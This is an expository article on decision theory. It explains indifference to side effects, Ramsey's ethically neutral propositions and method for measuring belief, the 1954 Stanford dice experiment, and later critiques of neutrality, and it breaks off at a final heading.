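# Indifference to unrequested consequences in decision theory

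## Preference, indifference and the things an agent was not asked about

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit with its beliefs and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Much of the theory is normative, meaning that it concerns what a reasonable agent would choose given its beliefs and aims, whether or not those aims are good.

An agent's actions have many effects besides the ones it aims for. Someone who drives to work wears down the tyres and takes a parking space that somebody else could have had, and may neither want nor mind either result. An unrequested consequence is a result like these, which counts neither for nor against the act in the agent's objective. Decision theorists have had a practical reason to be precise about this indifference, because they try to infer people's beliefs from their choices. If a person can choose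 between a prize when a coin lands heads and the same prize when it lands tails, and she picks heads, she presumably thinks heads more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses this inference to introduce the measurement of belief, but it holds only if the prize is worth the same to her however the coin lands. Inferring beliefs from choices therefore requires conditions that the chooser does not care about, and a definition of what not caring means.

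A small example raises most of the difficulties. Someone asks an agent to deliver a parcel to an office at the back of a building and says nothing about lights. The agent can walk through the front hall or go round by the yard. The hall is dark, so on that route the agent has to switch on the light, and because it leaves by the door at the far end, the light stays on. If it goes by the yard, the light stays off. Let L be the proposition that the hall light is on after the delivery, and not-L the proposition that it is off.

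### Acts, conditions and consequences

The usual way of laying out a decision comes from Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Savage starts from states of the world, each a description that leaves out nothing relevant, and consequences, which are anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth, perhaps rotten, still in its shell. Breaking the sixth into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first gives a six-egg or five-egg omelet, with a saucer to wash in either case. Throwing it away gives a five-egg omelet and wastes the sixth egg if it was good. Savage includes the washing-up because the cook minds it, and leaves out the eggshells because the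 cook does not mind them.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey opens *The Logic of Decision* (1965) with a section called "Acts, Conditions, Consequences", and *condition* is often a more convenient term than Savage's *state*. A condition is a proposition on which the result of an act may depend. It can settle a single matter, such as whether a gate is locked, whereas a state in Savage's sense has to settle every relevant matter.

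Suppose the yard has such a gate. Going through the yard is quicker if the gate is open, but if it is locked, the agent has to walk back and the parcel arrives late.

| | Gate open | Gate locked |
|---|---|---|
| Through the hall | parcel on time, light on | parcel on time, light on |
| Round by the yard | parcel early, light off | parcel late, light off |

The gate can head the columns because the agent's choice of route has no effect on it. The route determines L, so the light goes in the cells as part of the consequence. If a caretaker had already set the light for the night, L would be a condition like the gate, and the agent could bet on it. In *Decision Theory*, Bradley (2014) calls the difference between states and consequences pragmatic rather than logical, and Jeffrey treats acts, conditions and consequences alike as propositions.

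Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, state that the outcomes in a decision matrix must specify everything that matters to the agent. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what goes wrong otherwise. The police question two partners in crime separately. If both confess, each serves five years; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight; if both stay silent, each serves one. A prisoner who cares only about her own sentence does better by confessing, whatever her partner does. But if she wants their combined sentence to be as short as possible, the outcomes must include his sentence too. Silence is then better whatever he does, because the total is eight years rather than ten if he confesses, and two rather than eight if he does not.

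No decision table can list every feature of an outcome. Bradley counts a feature as relevant if the choice is sensitive to the values one might reasonably give it. Whether to take an umbrella depends on the probability of rain, but not on the probability of a dust storm on Mars. Including irrelevant features does no harm in principle, but it takes time and effort. If the parcel table leaves out the light, it merges "on time, light on" with "on time, light off" and gives both the same value. This is a mistake unless the agent values them equally, and the shortened table does not show whether it does.

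### Preference and indifference

Decision theorists usually start from a single relation among options, "the agent regards this as at least as good as that", and define preference and indifference from it. The agent prefers A to B if it regards A as at least as good as B but not B as at least as good as A. It is indifferent between them if it regards each as at least as good as the other. Indifference is therefore a judgment that two options are equally good, and an agent can make that judgment only about options it has compared. On the simplest reading, an agent is indifferent to L when it regards L and not-L as equally good.

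To be a ranking, the relation must be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The standard theory also assumes completeness, which requires that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Completeness is easy to grant for a set of investment portfolios, but harder for an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where the agent has to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

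Theorists also disagree about what a preference is. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The dispute matters for indifference because an agent that faces two equally good options still has to take one of them. Savage saw that when a person regards two acts as equivalent, an observer learns nothing from which one he picks. His test for a tie was to add an arbitrarily small bonus to one of the acts. If the person is indifferent, he should then choose whichever act carries the bonus. Savage was not entirely satisfied with this test, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus, but he liked the alternative of asking people to introspect even less.

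### Probability, utility and expected utility

If an agent does not know whether the gate is locked, its decision must take into account how likely each consequence is and how much better one is than another, not just how it ranks them. The agent's degree of belief in a proposition A is a probability between 0 and 1, written P(A). The utility of a consequence is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible consequences, each weighted by the probability of the condition that would produce it. According to the orthodox theory, a rational agent chooses an act with the highest expected utility.

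Say the agent gives probability 0.7 to the gate's being open, and that an early parcel is worth 10 to it, a punctual one 6 and a late one 0. Leaving the light aside,

EU(yard) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

EU(hall) = 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 6

So it goes by the yard, and the hall stays dark.

The utilities are not entirely arbitrary, because they can be measured by finding options between which the agent is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the standard method to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It uses gambles, which are options of the form "X if P is true, Y if P is false". Suppose the late parcel is assigned a utility of 0 and the early one 10. If the agent is indifferent between a certain punctual delivery and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of an early one and a 0.4 chance of a late one, the punctual delivery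 has a utility of 6. The values 0 and 10 are conventional, like the numbers assigned to the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer, so a utility of 0 does not by itself mean that the agent is indifferent to anything.

Utility in this sense is also broader than pleasure or welfare. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes whatever motivates the agent, such as bodily cravings, moral commitments and the wish to be a certain kind of person. So even if the sender of the parcel said nothing about the light, it may matter to the courier because she hates wasting electricity.

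Suppose that leaving the light on changes the value of the hall route by w, which is positive if the agent likes a lit hall and negative if it dislikes the waste. The hall route is now worth 6 + w against 7 for the yard, so the agent still goes by the yard for every w below 1. An agent that is indifferent to the light (w = 0) therefore does the same as one that somewhat likes a lit hall (w = 0.5) and one that hates waste (w = −50). This calculation also assumes that the light is worth the same whether the parcel is early or late, which may well be false. A lit hall could comfort somebody waiting up for a late delivery but otherwise matter to no one.

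### Why the light might make no difference

In those cases the agent had an opinion about the light, even if only that w is 0. There are other ways for L to drop out of the choice, and they have little in common with one another:

- The agent ranks L and not-L exactly equal. It has considered the light, and a tie is its verdict.
- The agent is certain that L will not happen. It believes the bulb is dead, so its opinion of lit halls, however strong, has nothing to act on; Savage calls an event of this kind null.
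- The agent cannot compare L with not-L. A light left on wastes power and makes the hall safer, and the agent has no settled way of weighing the one against the other, which leaves it without a ranking and so without a tie.
- The agent has never considered L. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility only if it could factor the possibility into its decision without further evidence or reflection, and this agent could not.

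All four agents may go by the yard and leave the hall dark, but a little new information is enough to distinguish some of them. If they learn that the bulb works, the agent that thought it was dead now has a reason to consider its preferences about lighting, and may go through the hall as a result. If someone mentions the light, the agent that had never considered it has to form an opinion. Neither piece of information gives the agent that had compared the outcomes and ranked them equally any reason to change its mind.

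An agent can be more or less unaware of what it has not considered. It may have no idea that its route has effects it has overlooked, or it may suspect that there are some without being able to name one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these cases because only a suspected oversight can play a part in the agent's reasoning. An agent with such a suspicion may prefer the route it knows better. The general possibility of things like the light has then affected its choice, even though it never considered the light itself.

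### What remains to be settled

The example raises three questions. The first is what "does not care about L" means exactly. It could mean that the agent values L and not-L equally, but the agent might still care about L in combination with other things, as the late parcel and the person waiting up for it suggest. Ramsey wanted a stronger condition, which he called "ethically neutral": its truth or falsity makes no difference to the value of anything it is combined with. The term has nothing to do with morality. In his essay "Truth and Probability", Ramsey uses "good" and "bad" only for what a person desires or is averse to.

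Another question is whether an agent's choices can show that it does not care about a consequence. When the agent went by the yard, an observer who knew all its other utilities and its beliefs about the gate could conclude only that w was at most 1. To establish that w is 0, the observer would need to see choices between options that the agent values equally in every other respect, and would still have to distinguish indifference between them from an inability to compare them.

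An agent's indifference in one situation may also not hold in another. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes Emily, who cannot decide between a red mug and a blue one and somewhat arbitrarily buys the red. A little later someone offers her £1 to swap it for the blue one, and she declines. People commonly value things more once they own them. Emily was indifferent about which mug to get, but that indifference did not extend to giving up the red one. An agent with no view about the hall light on an ordinary evening may likewise want it on once it hears that someone with poor eyesight will be coming home through the hall.

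## Ramsey's ethically neutral propositions and how they measure belief

Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926 to argue that the laws of probability are a logic for beliefs that fall short of certainty. He first had to explain what it means to believe something to a degree of, say, two-thirds. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, stresses that Ramsey wanted "a purely psychological method of measuring belief", a way to find out how strongly a person actually believes something, whatever the evidence entitles her to believe.

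Ramsey thought that the feeling that goes with a belief does not show how strong the belief is, because people have hardly any feelings about the things they are surest of. He instead measured a belief by how far a person would act on it. But actions also depend on what the person wants, and Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, describes separating the two as the main difficulty. Suppose an observer sees the agent with the parcel go round by the yard. In the earlier calculation, the agent gave the gate a 0.7 probability of being open and valued a punctual parcel at 6. An agent that thinks the gate just as likely to be locked as open makes the same choice if it values a punctual parcel at only 4, since the yard is then worth 5 and the hall 4. The observer cannot tell from this choice whether the agent is confident about the gate or cares little for punctuality.

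The established way to measure a person's belief was to offer her bets for money and see which odds she would take. Ramsey considered this fundamentally sound but too narrow and too inexact. An extra pound may matter more to someone who has few, and some people enjoy betting while others dislike it. Offering a bet may also change the person's opinion about what she is betting on.

Ramsey's own method still uses gambles, but the prizes can be of any kind, and it measures their value instead of assuming it. It rests on a theory of choice, roughly that people maximise expected utility. Ramsey knew that psychologists had discarded this theory, but he compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is false but still useful. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, takes the theory to cover only the considered preferences of someone who is sober and not in distress.

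In symbols, let des(A) be the desirability of A, a number that measures how good it would be, by the agent's lights, for A to be true. Let p be the agent's degree of belief in P. The value of a gamble is then

des(X if P, Y if not-P) = p × des(X & P) + (1 − p) × des(Y & not-P)

Bradley points out that Ramsey says little to defend this formula. Ramsey needs it to interpret the choices he observes, much as a physicist needs some theory of heat to read a thermometer.

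### What Ramsey means by "ethically neutral"

The formula contains des(X & P), not des(X), because a person who wins X in this gamble gets it in a world where P is true. If she cares whether P is true, she is choosing between combinations of prize and condition, and the observer does not know what the condition contributes to their desirability. Ramsey deals with this by assuming that some conditions contribute nothing.

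Ramsey based his definition on a picture of the world that he shared with Wittgenstein, in which each atomic proposition can be true or false whatever the others are, and a list of the true ones fully describes a possible world. An atomic proposition is ethically neutral for a person if she considers any two worlds that differ only in whether it is true equally good. A proposition built from atomic ones with words like "and", "or" and "not" is ethically neutral if all its atomic propositions are. Philosophers have since doubted that anything meets this standard. Bradley drops the atomic propositions and requires of a neutral proposition P only that adding either P or not-P to any other proposition leave that other proposition's value unchanged.

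Because it covers "any two worlds", this condition requires much more than valuing P and not-P equally. For example, an agent might value a late delivery 1 more when the hall light is on, because someone is waiting up, and a punctual delivery 1 less, because the light wastes electricity. If the agent thinks late and punctual deliveries are equally likely whether or not the light is on, it values L and not-L equally. But L is still not ethically neutral for the agent, because the light changes the value of every delivery.

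Ramsey first describes the prizes as complete possible worlds, but a complete world already settles whether P is true. His method requires him to offer the same prize once on condition that P is true and once on condition that it is false. If the prize were a complete world, one of those offers would be contradictory. In a footnote he therefore asks the reader to think of these prizes as leaving P open. Elliott describes the result as a near-world, complete in every respect except P. If P is ethically neutral, a prize X has the same value whether P is true or false, so des(X & P) and des(X & not-P) both equal des(X).

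### A tie that reveals a probability of one half

Say that a woman wants a pet and prefers a puppy to a goldfish. P is a condition that is ethically neutral for her, perhaps that a certain coin lands heads. She can have either of two gambles:

- a puppy if P is true, a goldfish if it is false
- a goldfish if P is true, a puppy if it is false

If she thought P more likely than not, she would take the gamble that gives her the puppy when P is true. If she thought it less likely, she would take the other. So if she is indifferent between them, she must think P exactly as likely as not. Because P is neutral, its own value drops out of the formula, and her indifference means that

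p × des(puppy) + (1 − p) × des(goldfish) = p × des(goldfish) + (1 − p) × des(puppy)

Moving everything to the left gives

(2p − 1) × (des(puppy) − des(goldfish)) = 0

She prefers the puppy, so the second bracket is not zero. The first must be, and p = 1/2.

This swap test uses a choice to measure a degree of belief, without any information about how much she prefers the puppy. It works only if she prefers one of the prizes. If she had liked puppies and goldfish equally, she would have been indifferent between the gambles whatever she believed about P.

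Ramsey says he assumes, as an axiom, that a condition that passes the test with one pair of prizes passes it with every pair. Elliott notes that this axiom is not in Ramsey's list and does not seem to follow from the axioms that are. The assumption matters in practice because an observer can test the condition with only some of the possible pairs.

### Equal differences and a scale of value

The woman also likes kittens and rabbits, and her order of preference is puppy, kitten, rabbit, goldfish. This ranking does not show whether the step from kitten up to puppy is larger or smaller than the step from goldfish up to rabbit. Ramsey can compare the two steps now that he has a neutral condition with probability 1/2. He offers her these gambles:

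- a puppy if P is true, a goldfish if it is false
- a kitten if P is true, a rabbit if it is false

Suppose she is indifferent again. Each prize now has the same weight of 1/2, which cancels, leaving

des(puppy) + des(goldfish) = des(kitten) + des(rabbit)

and therefore

des(puppy) − des(kitten) = des(rabbit) − des(goldfish)

Switching from the upper gamble to the lower one would lose her the difference in value between a puppy and a kitten if P is true, and gain her the difference between a rabbit and a goldfish if P is false. She considers the loss and the gain equally likely, so if she is indifferent to switching, they must be equally large.

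Equal differences are enough to build a scale. Let the goldfish be worth 0 and the puppy 10. The observer looks for something she values as much as the gamble "a puppy if P, a goldfish if not-P". If it is a tortoise, the tortoise is worth 5. Something halfway between the tortoise and the puppy is worth 7.5, and further halving gives values as close together as needed. The scale also extends past its end points. If she is indifferent between a puppy and the gamble "a pony if P, a goldfish if not-P", the pony is worth 20. If she is indifferent between a goldfish and the gamble "a puppy if P, a snake if not-P", the snake is worth −10.

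Ramsey lists eight axioms, or conditions on a person's preferences, under which he thinks this procedure works. The first is that there is at least one ethically neutral proposition of probability 1/2. Elliott shows that the system fails without it, because most of the other axioms are about equal differences in value, which Ramsey defines using such a proposition. Another axiom requires that for any two prizes there is one whose value is exactly halfway between theirs. A person who meets that condition and is not indifferent to everything must have preferences among infinitely many prizes.

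Ramsey did not write out a proof because he thought that working out the details would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result valid only to two. Bradley reconstructs the proof from the mathematician Otto Hölder's theory of measurement, which gives conditions under which comparisons of differences determine a numerical scale. He does not think the axioms would persuade anyone to maximise expected utility, since one of them, which makes the comparison of differences transitive, has little to recommend it unless one already accepts the theory. He thinks they work much better as a statement of when measurement is possible.

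### Reading off other degrees of belief

With a scale of value, the observer can measure the woman's degree of belief in any proposition A, such as that it will rain tomorrow. He offers her a gamble that yields X if A is true and Y if it is false, where X and Y differ in value, and looks for a prize Z that she ranks level with the gamble. Then

des(Z) = P(A) × des(X) + (1 − P(A)) × des(Y)

Subtracting des(Y) from both sides gives des(Z) − des(Y) = P(A) × (des(X) − des(Y)), so

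P(A) = (des(Z) − des(Y)) / (des(X) − des(Y))

Ramsey describes this as roughly the odds at which she would bet on A if the stakes were differences in value instead of sums of money. Using 0 and 10 for the goldfish and the puppy doesn't affect the result. A different zero adds the same number to every value, which cancels in the subtractions, and a different unit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number.

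Ramsey requires that X include the truth of A and Y its falsity, so the values of the prizes already reflect whatever A contributes, and A does not have to be ethically neutral. Suppose the woman hates walking dogs in the rain. A puppy and a rainy day are worth only 8 to her, and a goldfish and a dry day are worth 0. If she is indifferent between the gamble and a prize worth 2, her degree of belief in rain is 2/8, or 0.25. An observer who ignored the weather and valued the puppy at 10 would get 0.2. This remedy can't be used in the swap test, because each prize there has to appear both with P and without it.

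The formula defines degree of belief only if it gives the same result for every suitable choice of X and Y, and if a Z always exists. It also relies on the assumption that her degrees of belief in A and not-A add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* make explicit.

To prove that the resulting numbers obey the laws of probability, Ramsey had to assume that for every value there is a world of that value in which A is true and another in which A is false. Bradley finds this inconsistent with the rest of Ramsey's framework. He instead assumes that for any propositions P and Q there is a proposition R such that P and R together are as good as Q. So however bad rain may be on average, there are circumstances in which it would be as good as anything else one could name. Bradley thinks this assumption is defensible because he holds that things are good or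 bad only under the conditions in which one expects them to come about.

### What goes wrong when the condition matters

Elliott's example of a condition that is not neutral is that puppies spread disease but kittens do not. Call this P, and suppose the woman's values are as follows.

| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Puppy | 8 | 10 |
| Kitten | 6 | 6 |

She prefers the puppy in either case, so the two pets look like suitable prizes for a swap test. The gambles are worth

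puppy if P, kitten if not-P: 8p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 2p

kitten if P, puppy if not-P: 6p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 4p

These are equal when 6p = 4, so she is indifferent when p = 2/3, and both gambles are then worth 7⅓. An observer who takes P to be neutral will conclude from her indifference that her degree of belief in P is 1/2. If her degree of belief is in fact 1/2, she will prefer the gamble that gives her the puppy when P is false, because it is worth 8 to her and the other is worth 7. The observer will then wrongly conclude that she thinks P unlikely.

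The mistake affects everything the observer measures with P. A kitten is worth 6 to her and a goldfish 0, whether or not P is true. Since her degree of belief in P is really 2/3, the gamble "a kitten if P, a goldfish if not-P" is worth 4 to her, the same as a rabbit. The observer, who thinks she considers the two outcomes equally likely, puts the rabbit halfway between the goldfish and the kitten, at 3. If she is later indifferent between a rabbit and the gamble "a kitten if it rains, a goldfish if it does not", he will put her degree of belief in rain at 3/6 when it is 4/6.

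It might seem that any condition the woman cares about would cause this trouble, but that is not so. Let P now be that her football team wins, which is worth 3 to her whichever pet she has. A puppy is worth 13 if the team wins and 10 if it loses, and a kitten 9 or 6. The gambles are worth

puppy if P, kitten if not-P: 13p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 7p

kitten if P, puppy if not-P: 9p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − p

and they are equal when p = 1/2, as they should be. She gets the extra 3 if the team wins, whichever gamble she has chosen, so both gambles gain 3p and the comparison between them stays the same. The comparisons of differences come out right for the same reason.

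What spoils the test is therefore interaction between the condition and the prizes. Let a be the amount by which she prefers the puppy to the kitten if P is true, and b the amount by which she prefers it if P is false. She is indifferent between the two gambles when p × a = (1 − p) × b, that is, when

p = b / (a + b)

This equals 1/2 only if a = b. In the disease example a is 2 and b is 4, and in the football example both are 4. If P made puppies so unattractive that she preferred the kitten, a would be negative and no probability would make her indifferent. The observer would then discard P without harm.

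Trying other prizes can expose some interactions, but not all. The disease condition passes the swap test with a puppy and a kitten when p is 2/3, but with a kitten and a goldfish she would prefer to have the kitten if P is true, so the observer would see that something was wrong. But if P halved the value of every pet, a would be half of b for every pair, and P would pass with all of them at p = 2/3. An observer can rule this out by asking whether she would rather have a puppy with P true or with P false, which is the comparison that Ramsey's definition calls for. That comparison also excludes the football match, although the match would not have interfered with the test, so ethical neutrality is sufficient for the swap test to work but not necessary.

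### The dice experiment at Stanford

In 1954 the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried a version of Ramsey's method on real people. They described the work in a technical report, *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes 1955), and published a revised and expanded account in the book *Decision Making* (1957). An earlier experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had measured the utility of small sums of money, but only by assuming that people's degrees of belief match the true odds. To avoid that assumption, Davidson and his colleagues needed a neutral event.

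Their subjects were nineteen male students who had signed up for odd jobs at a dollar an hour and expected to spend the session stapling. When they arrived, the experimenters told each student that he could gamble with his two dollars' pay instead, but that if he lost it all he would have to staple for the rest of the two hours without pay. Only one declined. The experimenters had privately promised the university's employment service that each student would average at least two dollars a session, and they could keep that promise by slipping in gambles that paid out whatever happened.

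The usual chance events did not work because most subjects favoured one side, whether the gamble depended on a coin toss, an odd or even number on a die, or whether two coins matched. A simple liking for heads cannot explain this, because it would add the same amount to both gambles, as the football match did. The subjects must have thought one side more likely or preferred winning on it, and we cannot tell which from their choices.

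Davidson and colleagues then had three dice made. One had the syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. The second paired WUH with XEQ, and the third paired QUG with QUJ. They picked these syllables because earlier research had found that people associate practically nothing with them. All nineteen subjects passed the swap test with all three dice.

They tested for a tie much as Savage suggested, by adding a small bonus to one side. In a typical offer, a subject could choose to win 5 cents on ZOJ and lose 5 on ZEJ, or to lose 5 cents on ZOJ and win 6 on ZEJ. Someone who thinks the syllables equally likely takes the second option for its extra cent. If he values money in proportion to its amount, this choice means his degree of belief in ZOJ is at most 11/21, or about 0.52. Other offers put the advantage on the opposite side, and together the offers confined the degree of belief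 to a narrow band around 1/2.

To build the scale, the experimenters gave a loss of 4 cents the value −1 and a gain of 6 cents the value +1. They then looked for a loss c such that a subject was indifferent between losing 4 cents for certain and a gamble between winning 6 cents and losing c. Since each outcome of the gamble has probability 1/2, indifference means that 1 + des(c) = −2, so losing c is worth −3. For someone who cares only about average winnings, c would be 14 cents, but one subject switched to the certain loss when c was between 10 and 11 cents. In the same way, the experimenters found amounts worth −5, 3 and 5, and checked them against each other in new gambles.

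The amounts were consistent for fifteen of the nineteen subjects, and twelve of those fifteen did not value money in proportion to its amount. Of the other four, two were reluctant to gamble with their pay, and two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. The experimenters measured eight subjects again between a few days and several weeks later, and seven gave substantially the same answers.

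Seven of the fifteen also took part in a measurement of belief. The experimenters rounded two opposite ends of a die so that it could land on only four sides, each with its own syllable. A subject might choose between these gambles:

- win the amount worth 3 if ZEJ comes up, lose 4 cents if it does not
- lose the amount worth −3 if ZEJ comes up, win 6 cents if it does not

If q is his degree of belief in ZEJ, he is indifferent when 3q − (1 − q) = −3q + (1 − q), which gives q = 1/4. If he preferred one gamble, the experimenters varied the amounts until his preference switched and calculated q from that point. They did this with three different sets of prizes, and the three results agreed for five of the seven subjects. Four of these five had a degree of belief below the true probability of 1/4, and the average over all five was about 0.21.

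Davidson and colleagues include the results on belief chiefly to illustrate the method, and five people are too few to show more than that. The results on utility are firmer, although the experimenters left out most of the checks in which one option was a certainty, because a taste for gambling could have distorted them. For a third of the subjects, they had to adjust the amount worth −3 for this reason. They also assumed that a subject who picked one option would always pick it again. This assumption held up well over two hours with simple gambles, but they expected it to fail in less controlled settings. They did not assume that the measured degrees of belief obey all the laws of probability. They required the degrees for an event and its opposite to add up to 1, but they did not require the degrees for any two exclusive events to add up to the degree for "one or the other", since there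 was some evidence that people violate this rule.

They did not directly test whether the dice were ethically neutral. The syllables passed the swap test with many different sums of money, but nobody asked the subjects whether 6 cents was worth the same after ZOJ as after ZEJ. It is hard to think of a reason why it would not be, which is the advantage of nonsense syllables. The dice also had to be neutral only with respect to winning and losing a few cents, which is far less than Ramsey's definition demands. Suppes and Walsh, in *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility*, later used the same kind of design to predict people's choices among small sums.

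### Whether people can believe the offers

The experimenters at Stanford could pay the prizes they offered. In Ramsey's full method, however, the prizes are possible worlds, or nearly so. Even the example with rain and the puppy required a prize that included a rainy day. Ramsey writes that we could find out a person's preferences if we had "the power of the Almighty" and could persuade her that we had it.

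Jeffrey objects to this in the section "Gambles as Causal Relationships" of *The Logic of Decision*. Suppose an experimenter offers a woman sunshine tomorrow if a coin lands heads and snow if it lands tails. To take this as a real option, she has to believe that either the coin or the experimenter can determine the weather. She believes neither, so the experimenter has to change her beliefs before he can measure them, and he may end up measuring beliefs he produced himself. As Elliott remarks, Ramsey had made the same complaint about bets for money, and it applies with greater force to Ramsey's own proposal.

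Bradley replies that the woman does not need to believe the offer. The experimenter can ask her which gamble she would prefer if both were reliable, and she can answer while remaining certain that nobody controls the weather. Her answers produce a ranking of the gambles, and the rest of Ramsey's method works as before. The experimenter now relies on what she says about her preferences rather than on her choices, which Bradley accepts. An experimenter who only watches choices could in principle apply the method to earthworms, whereas this version requires a subject who can understand a question and reflect on what she wants. But she only has to say which of two things she would rather have, not report that she believes in snow to degree 0.3, which is the kind of introspection Ramsey distrusted.

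This seems right about the power to deliver the prizes, but it leaves a difficulty about the condition. She has to answer using her actual degree of belief in P while imagining that a great deal depends on P. Elliott suggests instructing her to do so, but leaves open how well people can follow that instruction. The Stanford subjects give some reason for caution. They believed the offers, which were genuine, yet some of them changed their choices merely because the same syllable had gone with attractive prizes several times in a row. The experimenters avoided this by changing dice after every throw, which they could do because one nonsense syllable served as well as another. An experimenter who wants to measure someone's belief about tomorrow's weather can't replace the proposition in this way.

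## Whether any condition is ethically neutral

Ramsey's first axiom requires at least one ethically neutral proposition that the agent believes to degree 1/2. The usual candidate is a coin toss. Elliott remarks that people sometimes use coins to settle decisions partly because they don't care how a coin lands in itself. But a neutral condition must also leave the value of everything else unchanged, and how hard that is depends on what "everything else" includes.

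The table gives four versions: Ramsey's definition, Bradley's, a narrower form of Bradley's that Elliott sets out, and a still narrower one that the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel suggested. A proposition "leaves P open" if it is compatible with both P and not-P.

| Definition | P is ethically neutral if the agent is indifferent between |
|---|---|
| Ramsey | any two possible worlds that differ only in whether P is true, where P is atomic |
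| Bradley | Q, "P and Q" and "not-P and Q", for every proposition Q that leaves P open |
| Elliott | X, "P and X" and "not-P and X", for every outcome X that leaves P open |
| Sobel | an outcome with P true and the same outcome with P false, for a few chosen outcomes |

Q must leave P open, because otherwise Q could be not-P, and "P and Q" would be a contradiction. This restriction makes necessary truths and contradictions automatically neutral, since no proposition leaves them open. They are useless as conditions for a gamble, so the important question is whether any contingent proposition, one that could be true or false, is neutral.

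### Worlds that differ in a single fact

Ramsey's definition relies on logical atomism, the view of Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein that reality fundamentally consists of logically simple facts. On this view, complex truths such as "all electrons are negatively charged" depend on these simple facts. The definition also requires the simple facts to be independent of one another.

Sobel argued that even if there are such facts, hardly anything is neutral in Ramsey's sense. His example is the proposition that Dan Quayle, a former US vice-president, has an even number of hairs on his head. Sobel did not care about Quayle's hair, but in some possible worlds he has bet money on it, and he thought that some of these worlds differ in value for him just because the number is even in one and odd in another. He believed that the same argument would work for any atomic proposition, and therefore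 that no atomic proposition is neutral for anyone.

Elliott answers that Sobel has compared the wrong worlds. Suppose Sobel bets that Quayle has an even number of hairs, wins and collects $100. Ramsey's definition compares this world with one in which Quayle has an odd number of hairs but every other atomic respect is the same, including the payouts of any bets, so Sobel still collects $100. A world in which he loses the bet and does not get the $100 differs from the original in more than the hair, so the definition does not apply to that pair.

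This is a complete answer for someone who cares only about the money. But a bettor might mind keeping money she did not win. She would then prefer the world in which the number is even to the world in which it is odd and the other party pays her by mistake, although her bank balance is the same in both. People could bet on any proposition, so for every proposition there is a possible world in which someone with this scruple has a reason to care whether it is true, and Sobel's conclusion stands for her.

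Atomism is a more serious difficulty. According to Elliott, contemporary philosophers by and large reject the part of Wittgenstein's view that gives sense to "worlds that differ only in P". The view has since had a revival. In *Logical Atomism*, Gómez and Rubenstein (2026) defend its central claim that fundamental reality is logically simple. But they distinguish this from the claim that the simple facts are independent of one another, which they think is hard to maintain in full generality. If a boulder is at least as massive as a brick, and the brick is at least as massive as a pebble, then the boulder must be at least as massive as the pebble, so that last fact could not change while the other two stayed the same. Ramsey's definition requires independence, so the revival does not rescue it.

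Atomism would not make it easy to show that a coin toss is neutral either. The proposition that a coin lands heads is presumably not atomic, and a complex proposition is neutral in Ramsey's sense only if all its atomic parts are. This rule also makes neutrality depend on wording. Suppose P is neutral and Q is not. "P, and either Q or not-Q" is true in exactly the same circumstances as P, but it is not neutral because it contains Q. Elliott credits this observation to the philosopher Rachael Briggs.

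Ramsey thought that he could probably give an equivalent definition without Wittgenstein's theory of propositions. Bradley's definition is an attempt to do so.

### Why nothing is neutral in Bradley's sense

Bradley himself concluded that no proposition is neutral towards every prospect. Suppose a woman would like a puppy, and consider the gamble "a puppy if the coin lands heads". Even if she does not care about coins, news that this one has landed heads makes the gamble more attractive to her, so the toss is not neutral towards the gamble. The same argument works for any condition. Bradley also concluded that Ramsey's method needs only propositions that are neutral towards other propositions, so Bradley's definition of neutrality leaves gambles out.

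The trouble is that an ordinary proposition can behave like a gamble. Elliott, who thanks Briggs and Alan Hájek for the point, asks us to consider this one, which we can call Q:

(the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000) or (the coin lands tails and someone kicks me in the shins)

Q leaves open how the coin lands. If we add that it lands heads, we rule out the second half of Q and are left with heads and $100,000. If we add tails, we are left with tails and a kick. For heads to be neutral in Bradley's sense, a person would have to rank both results level with Q, and therefore with each other, which almost nobody would do.

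Nothing in this depends on coins or money. Let P be any contingent proposition, and let X and Y be propositions that leave P open, with X preferred to Y. Let Q be "(P and X) or (not-P and Y)", and suppose that P is neutral in Bradley's sense. Then, writing ~ for "ranked level with":

X ~ (P and X), because X leaves P open

(P and X) ~ (P and Q), because they are logically equivalent

(P and Q) ~ Q ~ (not-P and Q), because Q leaves P open

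(not-P and Q) ~ (not-P and Y), because they are logically equivalent

(not-P and Y) ~ Y, because Y leaves P open

Since indifference is transitive, the agent must be indifferent between X and Y. But the agent prefers X to Y, so P cannot be neutral. A contingent proposition can be neutral in this sense only for someone who is indifferent among all the propositions that leave it open.

The result is a particular problem for the swap test. The test requires two prizes, one preferred to the other and both leaving P open, and these are exactly the X and Y of the proof. So whenever an observer can run the test on P, P is not neutral in Bradley's sense, and no proposition meets Bradley's definition of a neutral proposition of probability 1/2.

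### Whether being nearly neutral is enough

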